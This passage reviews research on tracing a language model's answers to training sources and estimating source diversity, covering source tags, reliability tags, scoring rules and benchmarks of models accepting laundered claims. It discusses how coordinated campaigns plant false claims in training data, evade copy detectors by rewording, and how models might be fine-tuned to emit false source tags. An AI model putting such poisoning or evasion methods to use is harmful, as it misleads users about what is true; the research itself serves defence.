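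The tagged models scored lower than the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Llama's accuracy fell from 58.6% to 52.1%, while Qwen's fell by only 1.4 points. The extra training may account for some of the loss, because the tagged models weren't compared on this test with models trained on the same data without tags.

In the first of three further experiments that made the task harder, the researchers replaced the single TOFU tag with 199 tags for individual authors, and the BeaverTails tag with 14 for kinds of unsafe content. The models' own tags beat the text-based methods on both. But many questions about an author include the author's name, which reveals the correct tag.

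The second experiment used questions that needed facts from two sources, although the models had trained only on questions about one source at a time. Llama named both sources for 99.6% of questions and Qwen for 99.8%, compared with 95.8% and 94.5% for the classifier. This measure was generous because a question counted as a success if both correct tags appeared at least once across ten sampled responses, with no penalty for wrong tags. With almost deterministic sampling, Llama's score fell to 82%.

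For the third experiment, they had another model write new questions from the facts about the authors in TOFU, often combining several facts. Both models scored 100% on questions derived from 576 held-out examples. But the correct tag was always TOFU, so a model that gave that answer every time would also have scored 100%. The models did tell the datasets apart in the main test, so they don't always answer "TOFU", but this experiment adds little evidence that the tags depend on the facts.

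### Resemblance and cause

An older method makes it easier to see what a tag measures. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model on text that began with codes for properties such as its source. Such a model can calculate how probable a text x is under each code, and Bayes' rule converts the results into a probability for each source:

p(source | x) ∝ p(x | source) × p(source)

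This probability is high if x is the kind of text that the source contains. It doesn't depend on whether training on that source made the model write x. The formula would also assign a source to a letter that a person wrote.

The debug-mode loss has the same limitation. It rewards the model for giving TOFU's tag to TOFU's examples, whether the model learned the answer from TOFU or could already produce it. Pang and colleagues expect embedded markers to give more conclusive answers, but the model's output here shows only which tag it assigns the highest probability.

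Mo and colleagues report Qwen's accuracy before any of this training, which roughly shows how it would answer without the datasets.

| Dataset | Correct before training (%) | Correct after training (%) | Correct tag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 8.1 | 97.3 | 91.7 |
| ChatDoctor | 13.3 | 89.6 | 98.0 |
| BeaverTails | 10.0 | 69.6 | 98.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 14.1 | 87.8 | 90.2 |
| WMDP | 77.1 | 78.2 | 100.0 |

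The tags were most accurate on WMDP, where training hardly changed the model's accuracy. Qwen must already have known how to answer at least 70% of the WMDP questions it got right after training. The tags correctly identified the dataset the questions came from, but Qwen can't have first learned most of those answers from it. In contrast, Qwen could only have learned the TOFU answers from that dataset, because the questions are about invented authors. Some of the rise in accuracy on the first four datasets may come from learning the expected style of answer.

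The model also had no way to attribute an answer to its original pretraining, because every debug-mode example ended with one of the five tags and none of them stood for pretraining.

The experiment with two sources supports the same conclusion. Llama answered only 30% of the questions correctly and Qwen 21%, although both models nearly always named the right pair of sources. They could recognise which sources a question required without being able to combine what they had learned from those sources.

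Mo and colleagues answered the objection by turning the ChatDoctor and TruthfulQA questions into multiple-choice questions with two options and instructing the models to answer with a single letter. The models still named the right dataset at a high rate, while the text-based methods did far worse, scoring nearly zero on TruthfulQA. Since a single letter has no style, the models can't have been relying on the style of their answers.

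This only partly answers the objection. The text-based methods were given just the letter, whereas the model had also processed the question, and a question about a rash looks like ChatDoctor in any format. A fairer comparison would give the classifier the question too. If the classifier then matched the model, the format test would not be evidence that the tag depends on where the model learned the answer.

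### Removing the named source

The deciding test is to remove all text under the tag the model names and retrain, as with any other suspected group of documents. For comparison, the developer would also do a separate retraining run after removing an equal amount of text under a different tag. If the belief disappears only in the first case, the text under the named tag was a cause. If the belief survives the first removal, the model may have named the tag only because the text under it resembles the answer, or that text may have contributed to a belief that other sources could support without it.

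Mo and colleagues didn't run this test, although with five fine-tuning datasets it would take only about five more training runs per model. They built a different feature that could be mistaken for it. When a developer puts a dataset's tag in the prompt, the model refuses nearly all questions from that dataset and answers nearly all others. The model has only learned to refuse questions that look like the dataset's, and whatever it learned from the dataset is still in the weights.

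A cleaner experiment would use invented claims and assign each one at random to a dataset, keeping subjects and style the same across datasets. The model then couldn't choose the right tag by recognising the subject, and the researchers would know each claim's true source. Khalifa and colleagues' corpus comes close to this design, because every document used the same sentence templates. Their 47% isn't directly comparable with Mo and colleagues' 96%, because Khalifa's model chose among 100,000 identifiers and Mo's among five tags. But the 47% is better evidence that a model can learn to link a fact to its source.

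*Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) draws a similar distinction for text that language models generate. A detector can accurately identify which model wrote a training text even if the source makes no difference to a model trained on it. To test whether it does, the paper's experiments retrained models on selected text for three rounds. The results didn't show that selecting text by its source worked better than the alternative.

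### Whether models learn more from reliable sources

Source labels might also reduce a campaign's effect if they helped models give less weight to unreliable sites. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of pretraining. A model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched one trained on 240 billion tokens without the names. The researchers left the names out of the loss, so the model learned to use source labels but not to produce them.

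Random strings worked as well as the domain names, so the benefit came from showing the model which pages belonged together and didn't depend on what the names meant. But the model also learned something about what each site was like. On a test of common sense, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

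Other kinds of label have had mixed results. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that full web addresses sped up pretraining but that topic labels and quality scores did not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that such labels can help if they are detailed enough, which may explain why short topic descriptions had worked for Gao and colleagues. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt. This could be a drawback in answering users' questions, which are often short and don't come with a source label.

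Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether models favour some sources over others. They trained models on invented biographies. Seven-eighths of the text was junk about people who rarely appeared more than once. The junk cut the amount of useful knowledge the models stored by up to a factor of 20. When every useful text began with a special token, which stood in for a domain name, the loss was only a factor of two. The models learned to favour the texts with the token without explicit instruction. But the useful texts were no more accurate than the junk. They counted as useful because their facts recurred about 100 times, which a campaign can easily arrange for its own claims.

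In work that preceded their study of training order, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, came closer to testing reliability. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion weights in two stages:

- **First stage:** the model trained on statements of who each alias was, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Statements with one random tag always agreed with the answers, and those with another tag never did.
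- **Second stage:** the model trained on statements about new aliases, with the same two tags but no questions.

Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when the statements about them had carried the reliable tag. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it was stronger in larger models. The researchers couldn't explain one exception. When asked directly who an alias was, the model did better if the statements had carried a completely new tag than if they had carried the reliable one.

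*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar finding for conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two news sources. After finetuning on examples that supported one source more often, models recalled that source's description. Apparent credibility made little difference in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because their synthetic documents didn't come with a record of right and wrong answers that a model could use to learn which sources to trust.

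When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the reliable tag right only 95% of the time, the model relied on that tag's false statements more than on the other tag's true ones. This result is the more worrying one because a campaign could use a site that is nearly always accurate to plant a false claim. The model also treats a source as more reliable when it agrees with the rest of the training data, and the researchers warn that widespread conspiracy theories could supply that agreement. A campaign could also supply it by having some of its sites confirm what others report.

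A model can give a source more weight in training without keeping a readable record of having done so. When each statement began with the alias, a linear probe could recover from the model's activations which tag the alias had come with, but it could not when the tag came first, as in the main experiment.

### Campaigns that tags miss

Site names are the easiest labels to get because web archives already record them, but a campaign's organiser decides how many sites to use. A model trained with site labels on all 88 Pravda sites would learn the same claim under 88 different names, and nothing in the labels would connect them.

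If a campaign spreads its pages over many small sites, the model has little text from which to learn that any one of them is unreliable. In Gao and colleagues' corpus, the top 2% of sites supplied 65% of the text, and each of the rest supplied at most about 100 documents. Allen-Zhu and Li also mention that junk text often comes from so many websites that it is hard to give it a single identifier.

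If the organiser posts on other people's sites, a label that names the site also covers text the organiser didn't write. Peptide sellers who post covertly on Reddit, for example, share its label with millions of honest users. Most of the Chinese state media text that Waight and colleagues found was also on sites outside the known government and news domains.

A label for the organiser would solve both problems, but the developer can add one only if they know about the campaign before training. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't add labels to a finished model. Khalifa and colleagues suggest saving money by labelling only sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. That would make tracing harder, because a model restricted to those labels would have to cite a reliable source for a claim it had learned from a campaign.

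Developers could train the model on site or document labels, while investigators keep a separate table of who controls each site and update it after training as they expose new networks. To trace an answer, investigators would read the probability of every label and add up the probabilities for sites with the same owner. If each of the 88 Pravda labels had a probability of 1%, the sum would be 88%, even though a search for labels above 5% would find none of them and ten sampled responses could reveal at most ten.

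No one appears to have tested this method on a coordinated campaign. The model would have to spread its probability over dozens of sources in proportion to what each contributed, whereas Mo and colleagues' hardest test involved two. They leave open whether tags would still work with millions of overlapping sources. They also warn that someone could fine-tune a model to produce false tags, so an investigator would need to know who trained the model before relying on the sources it names.

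## Training a model to report source diversity and uncertainty

A list of sources doesn't show how many of them are independent. If a model correctly cited all 400 of the manufacturer's posts about the sweetener, a user could easily mistake the length of the list for strong support. The user also needs an estimate of the claim's source diversity. For the sweetener, a full report might read:

- 400 training documents make this claim;
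- they amount to about two independent sources;
- there is a 70% chance that one organiser supplied most of them;
- the origin of 60 documents is unknown;
- the claim has a 55% chance of being true.

To train a model to make such reports, a developer first needs a definition of "about two independent sources" that software can score.

### Two ways to count sources

Suppose n reports estimate the same quantity, with errors of the same typical size. Let r be the average correlation between the errors of two reports, so that r is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Averaging n reports with unrelated errors divides the variance of the error by n. Correlated errors only partly cancel, so averaging divides the variance by a smaller number:

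effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

With r = 0.9, 100 documents count as 100/90.1, or about 1.1. Further documents hardly help, because the result approaches 1/r as n grows.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) traces the formula to survey sampling in the 1960s and shows that it is exact when the errors are normally distributed and every pair of errors is equally correlated. The formula is an approximation for yes-or-no reports. Shao and colleagues calculated the exact weight of a source whose three reports agree, when each report is right 65% of the time.

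| Correlation between the reports | Formula | Exact weight, in independent reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Another measure uses only the share s of the documents that comes from each origin:

effective number of origins = 1 / Σ s²

Suppose 91 of 100 documents come from one origin and the other nine each come from a different one. The effective number of origins is 1/(0.91² + 9 × 0.01²), or about 1.2, even though the documents have ten origins.

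The correlation formula also gives 1.2 if documents from the same origin have identical errors and documents from different origins have unrelated errors. Otherwise, the two measures differ.

| 100 documents | Correlation measure | Share measure |
|---|---|---|
| 91 copies of one text and nine unrelated reports | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| One organiser pays 100 writers, who each check some of the facts (r = 0.5) | 2.0 | 1 |
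| 100 separate authors all rely on the same flawed data (r = 0.3) | 3.3 | 100 |

The share measure requires a record of who was behind each document. The correlation measure also requires knowing how often the reports are wrong together, which nobody has measured for most claims on the web. Bara measured it in an artificial case by having a small language model read the same memo up to 32 times and estimate a fictional company's revenue. If the model's misreadings had been independent, the correlation r would have been 0.33, and the 32 estimates would have counted as 2.8 independent estimates. But the model tended to repeat its mistakes, which raised r to about 0.81 and lowered the count to 1.2. Articles that one language model has reworded many times may share errors in the same way.

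Both measures give every document equal weight, as the pretraining loss does. They therefore describe whose text the model learned from, which can differ from the amount of evidence. A reader who knew the origins of the 91 copies would count them once and have ten independent reports. An organiser could discredit a well-supported claim by adding 91 copies to nine independent reports, which lowers the effective number from 9 to 1.2 without removing any evidence. A report on source diversity should therefore give the number of origins as well as the effective number.

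### Three kinds of uncertainty

A model can be uncertain about whether a claim is true, which documents taught it the claim, and whether those documents had independent origins. A single confidence figure can't express all three. When a health ministry publishes accurate advice under a hundred bylines, the advice is almost certainly true, but it also almost certainly has one origin. A model could also be sure that it learned about a sweetener from particular blog posts, but not know whether one company paid for them all.

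Bara analyses a case in which two reports each have a 70% chance of being right, and both answer yes to a question for which yes and no were equally likely beforehand. The probability of yes is 70% if the second report is a copy of the first, and 84.5% if it is independent. The reports read the same either way, so any rule that estimates this probability from their content alone must be off by at least 7 percentage points in one of the two cases.

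Suppose that in half of all such pairs, one report is a copy of the other. Copies always agree, while independent reports of this quality agree 58% of the time, so agreement raises the chance of copying to 63%. The probability of yes is then 75%. Reporting the 63% as well is useful because a user who later learns that the second report was a copy can correct the estimate to 70%.

### Why repetition raises confidence

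A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% probability are right. Pretraining encourages a different kind of calibration, in which probabilities match how often statements appear in the training text, regardless of who wrote them.

How often a claim appears in training text is often a good guide to whether it is true, at least for facts that can't be inferred from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the publication date of a novel as an example of a fact that a model can learn only through repetition. It also describes a theorem by Kalai and Vempala, which implies that a model calibrated to its training text must generate false statements at a rate tied to how many facts appear only once in that text. The overview *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) notes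 that models produce more false claims about rare medical conditions, which have little coverage.

Extra copies of a claim can make a model more confident without adding information. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), researchers gave more weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data, in simple models that predict the next word from the previous few. This halved the rate of false statements in some cases but made the models' calibration worse. The extra weight helped because the examples were true, but a campaign's copies give a claim more weight whether or not it is true.

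Training a model to state its confidence may not correct this. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy averaged 0.73 after training, compared with 0.04 for the confidence the untrained models stated. But on subjects far from the training questions, the predictions mostly followed how consistently the model would choose the same option. For one model tested on new medical topics, predicted accuracy correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with actual accuracy.

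Consistency in that study is 1 minus the ratio of the entropy of the model's answers to the highest possible entropy. If a model gives one wrong option a probability of 97% and the other three options 1% each, its accuracy is 1% but its consistency is 88%. Yax and colleagues found that trained models were often badly overconfident on questions like this. They didn't test claims from campaigns, but a falsehood that the training text repeats and rarely contradicts would probably produce the same pattern.

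### A training design

A developer could train and test reports of source diversity in five steps:

1. **Invent the claims.** The model then can't know the answers from earlier training. Each origin asserts the truth 70% of the time, so the developer can calculate how probable each claim is, given what its independent origins assert.
2. **Vary documents and origins separately.** Some claims get 1,000 documents from one origin, and others get ten documents from ten origins. If the two numbers rose together, a model could do well by estimating how common a claim is.
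3. **Give every organiser some recognisable habits,** such as recurring mistakes, a set of sites or pages on other subjects. By the identical-text argument, the model can't learn about origins that leave no trace in its training data.
4. **Train the model to report.** After it has trained on the documents, it practises answering questions about some of the claims, and the developer scores its reports against the records.
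5. **Test it on the remaining claims,** including claims from organisers that never appeared in the practice questions.

Bara has already used the separation in step 2 to test formulas for combining reports. One formula treated all reports as independent. Its 95% intervals contained the company's true revenue 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports of the same memo. With 16 reports of 16 different memos, they contained it 93% of the time, so the overconfidence came only from dependence between the reports.

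Step 4 needs a proper scoring rule, which gives a model its best expected score when it reports the probability it actually believes. One example is the Brier score, which penalises a report by (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose that among claims with similar traces, 30% have independent sources. A model that reports a probability q of independence has an expected penalty of

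0.3 (1 − q)² + 0.7 q² = (q − 0.3)² + 0.21

which is lowest at q = 0.3.

| Reported probability of independence | Expected Brier penalty | Expected penalty if scored by the plain distance between q and y |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Scoring by plain distance would teach the model to report "certainly not independent" every time, because plain distance is not a proper scoring rule. To score the number of origins, the developer could ask the model for a probability for each of several ranges, such as one, two to five, and more than five, and add up the squared errors.

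Training with a proper scoring rule calibrates a model's reports only for a mixture of claims like the one used in training. If half the training claims came from campaigns, the model might correctly learn to report an 80% chance of a campaign when it finds certain traces. Where only 1% of claims come from campaigns, the same traces would justify about 4%. A developer would have to adjust the reports for the base rate on the real web, which is unknown.

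### What researchers have tried

No published study appears to have trained a model to report the source diversity of claims it learned in training. DebugLM's tags identify the dataset behind an answer but don't show how many independent origins a claim had. The closest attempt trained models to report how often they had seen something.

A probability alone doesn't show how much data supports it. For example, a string that occurred twice and one that occurred 200 times may both have been followed by the same letter every time. In *Supervised Evidential Learning in Next-Token Prediction*, Wang (2026) proves that the same output minimizes the usual losses in both cases if the model is flexible enough to fit each string separately. Ordinary training therefore doesn't directly reward the model for recording the count.

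Wang gave small models that predict text letter by letter an extra output for the count, and trained them on *Moby-Dick* or *Emma*. For 80% of the distinct eight-letter strings, training also rewarded the model for reporting the right count. For the other 20%, the correlations between reported and actual counts were 0.17 and 0.21 after adjusting for the model's confidence in the next letter. Without count training, these correlations were close to zero.

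A further experiment suggests that even this modest success didn't come from remembering the counts. Wang repeated 150 passages eight more times and trained the models again. On a logarithmic scale, the reported counts rose by at most about 2% of the amount they should have. With random strings, the models learned the counts they had practised but couldn't report the others. Wang thinks they had learned how common certain kinds of string usually are. The models were tiny, so a larger one might do better. Any study of source diversity should still include the same test.

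Training a model to discount copies is easier when the prompt identifies them. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave sets of reports to two models, each with about 4 billion weights, and stated which reports relayed earlier ones. They trained the models on the exact Bayesian probability for each set. They also penalized one version of each model if its answer changed after a report that only relayed an earlier one, or if its answer changed by the wrong amount after new evidence.

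After eight relays, the models trained without these penalties had shifted by about 1.0 to 1.1 in log-odds, enough to move a probability from 50% to around 74%. With the penalties, the shift was about 0.1, or from 50% to 53%. Errors in responding to new evidence also fell by more than 40%, so the models hadn't just learned to ignore all evidence. But the prompts always identified the relays correctly, whereas a model that learns from web pages must work out for itself which pages are copies.

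### Whether models discount copies in a prompt

A prompt can show a model exactly which page copied which, so judging source diversity from a prompt is easier than recalling the origins of training documents. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gave twelve models 100 sets of five web pages about invented subjects. All five pages in a set made the same claim, and their citations led back to one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. Another 96 sets supported matching claims with at least two independent primary records. A separate model judged whether each answer presented the claim as established fact.

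The researchers then ran a stricter test with 100 pairs of page sets. They wrote every page in the same neutral style. The two sets in each pair differed only in two citations, which determined whether the pages had one origin or two. The table gives the percentage of answers that described the claim as established, for eight of the twelve models.

| Model | One weak origin | Independent records | Neutral pages, one origin | Neutral pages, two origins |
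|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 100 | 68 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 79 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 92 | 0 | 50 |
| o3 | 5 | 100 | 12 | 71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 93 |

Haiku and Sonnet did well in the first test because they responded to an admission of weakness in the original page. In the neutral test, where the pages contained no such admission, both usually accepted the claim even if it had only one origin. Of the twelve models, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus changed their answers substantially in response to the citations. Campaign pages rarely contain admissions of weakness, so the neutral test better indicates how models would handle them.

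Some models could identify a weak origin but didn't reflect this in their answers. When asked directly, GPT-4o correctly marked 97 of the 100 weak-origin sets as weak or circular. When it had to answer from its own summary instead of the pages, it called 76 of the claims established. Attaching its earlier label to the summary cut this to three. Labels didn't help GPT-4o-mini because it couldn't judge the sources. It had marked only 23 sets correctly, and with its own labels attached, it still called 73 claims established.

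Jiao and colleagues then attached labels from Claude Opus to the summaries of four OpenAI models. With correct labels, the models called none of 400 weak-origin claims established, and they accepted all 384 claims that had independent records. When the labels came from a deliberately poor judge, the models accepted 159 of 164 weak-origin claims that carried a wrong label. A source-diversity report should therefore stay attached to the claim as a separate field, because a summary can easily drop it. But the model will probably repeat any mistake in that field in its answer.

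Some models discount copies too much. When told in a note that the reports were all one wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of Metales and colleagues' false claims, but it also rejected every true one. Given a single report and no note, it had accepted 64% of the false claims and nearly the same share of the true ones. Counting the copies as one report would have brought it back to about that rate, so it apparently treated the note as a warning against the claim.

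Without a note, the models relied on rough signs that reports were independent. Llama 3.2 accepted 71% of the false claims when three identical reports came from three outlets, but none when all three came from one outlet. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% with three identical reports and 100% with three reworded ones. A campaign's organiser can easily add outlets or reword the text.

Shao and colleagues tested the common instruction to count each source only once. Models received six yes-or-no reports, three from each of two sources, along with figures for how reliable and dependent the reports were. When the three reports from each source had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, which moved their answers further from the correct probabilities. The instruction also hurt Claude Haiku 5.5 when errors were independent, but helped it when reports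 from the same source were exact copies. An estimate of the effective number of sources would avoid this problem because it doesn't treat every source as either one report or three.

Models also differ widely in how much the independence of sources affects their choices. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) varied whether conflicting reports rested on independent observations. This changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but the newer GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. GPT-6 Sol based its choice almost entirely on the sources' past accuracy, which may be why independence had so little effect.

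### Objections and replies

**The true origins are usually unknown.** Investigators have exposed only some campaigns, and those may be the more careless ones. Developers can train a model on invented corpora, whose origins are known, but they can't use these to check its reports on real text. The model therefore needs to be able to answer "unknown origin". A developer could give that answer a fixed penalty, say 0.15. Under the Brier score, a model that honestly reports a probability q expects a penalty of q(1 − q), so it would do best to answer "unknown" whenever q was between about 18% and 82%. Users shouldn't treat "unknown" as a sign of independence, because campaign organisers have more reason than most publishers to hide who they are.

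**The model's reports may reflect only a topic's reputation.** A model could learn that claims about sweeteners often come from manufacturers and report low diversity for all of them, including those from independent laboratories. Wang's models failed similarly when they reported typical counts. A developer could test for this by putting two claims about the same invented product in the corpus, one from a single organiser and the other from ten separate authors. If the reports depended only on the topic, they would be the same for both claims. The developer could also add 1,000 copies of one claim and retrain. This should raise the reported number of documents without changing the reported number of origins.

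**Organisers can imitate source diversity.** Bara tested a program that estimated the number of sources by grouping reports with similar explanations. Making the explanations more varied raised the estimate by 1.4, while quadrupling the true number of sources raised it by only 0.04. Metales and colleagues had more success by checking whether a later article added new names, dates and figures. That test caught 91% of one language model's rewrites, but 74% when the model also invented some details. It caught only 17% of articles that journalists had based on the same source as an earlier article.

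Even a good copy detector can help a campaign's organiser if the model counts each group of copies it finds as a separate source. Metales and colleagues' original detector caught 92% of lightly edited copies. With ten copies, there is a 57% chance that it misses at least one, which then looks like a second source. A copy detector also can't link two sites that agree to promote the same falsehood without copying each other.

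An outside provenance index, like the table of site owners that investigators could keep alongside source labels, could supply evidence that the text lacks. Suppose a model assigns a 1% share to each of the 88 Pravda sites and to each of twelve unrelated sites. The share measure gives 100 effective origins without the index, but 1.3 once the index groups the Pravda sites together.

People would try to manipulate such an index. Bara points out that if independent evidence counts for more, participants gain by hiding what they have in common. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that a claimed source affects how much weight models give a message even when the claim is unverified, so the index shouldn't rely on what sites say about themselves. The index also can't prove that two sources are independent, because they may share an influence that nobody recorded, so it should report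 at most "no shared origin found".
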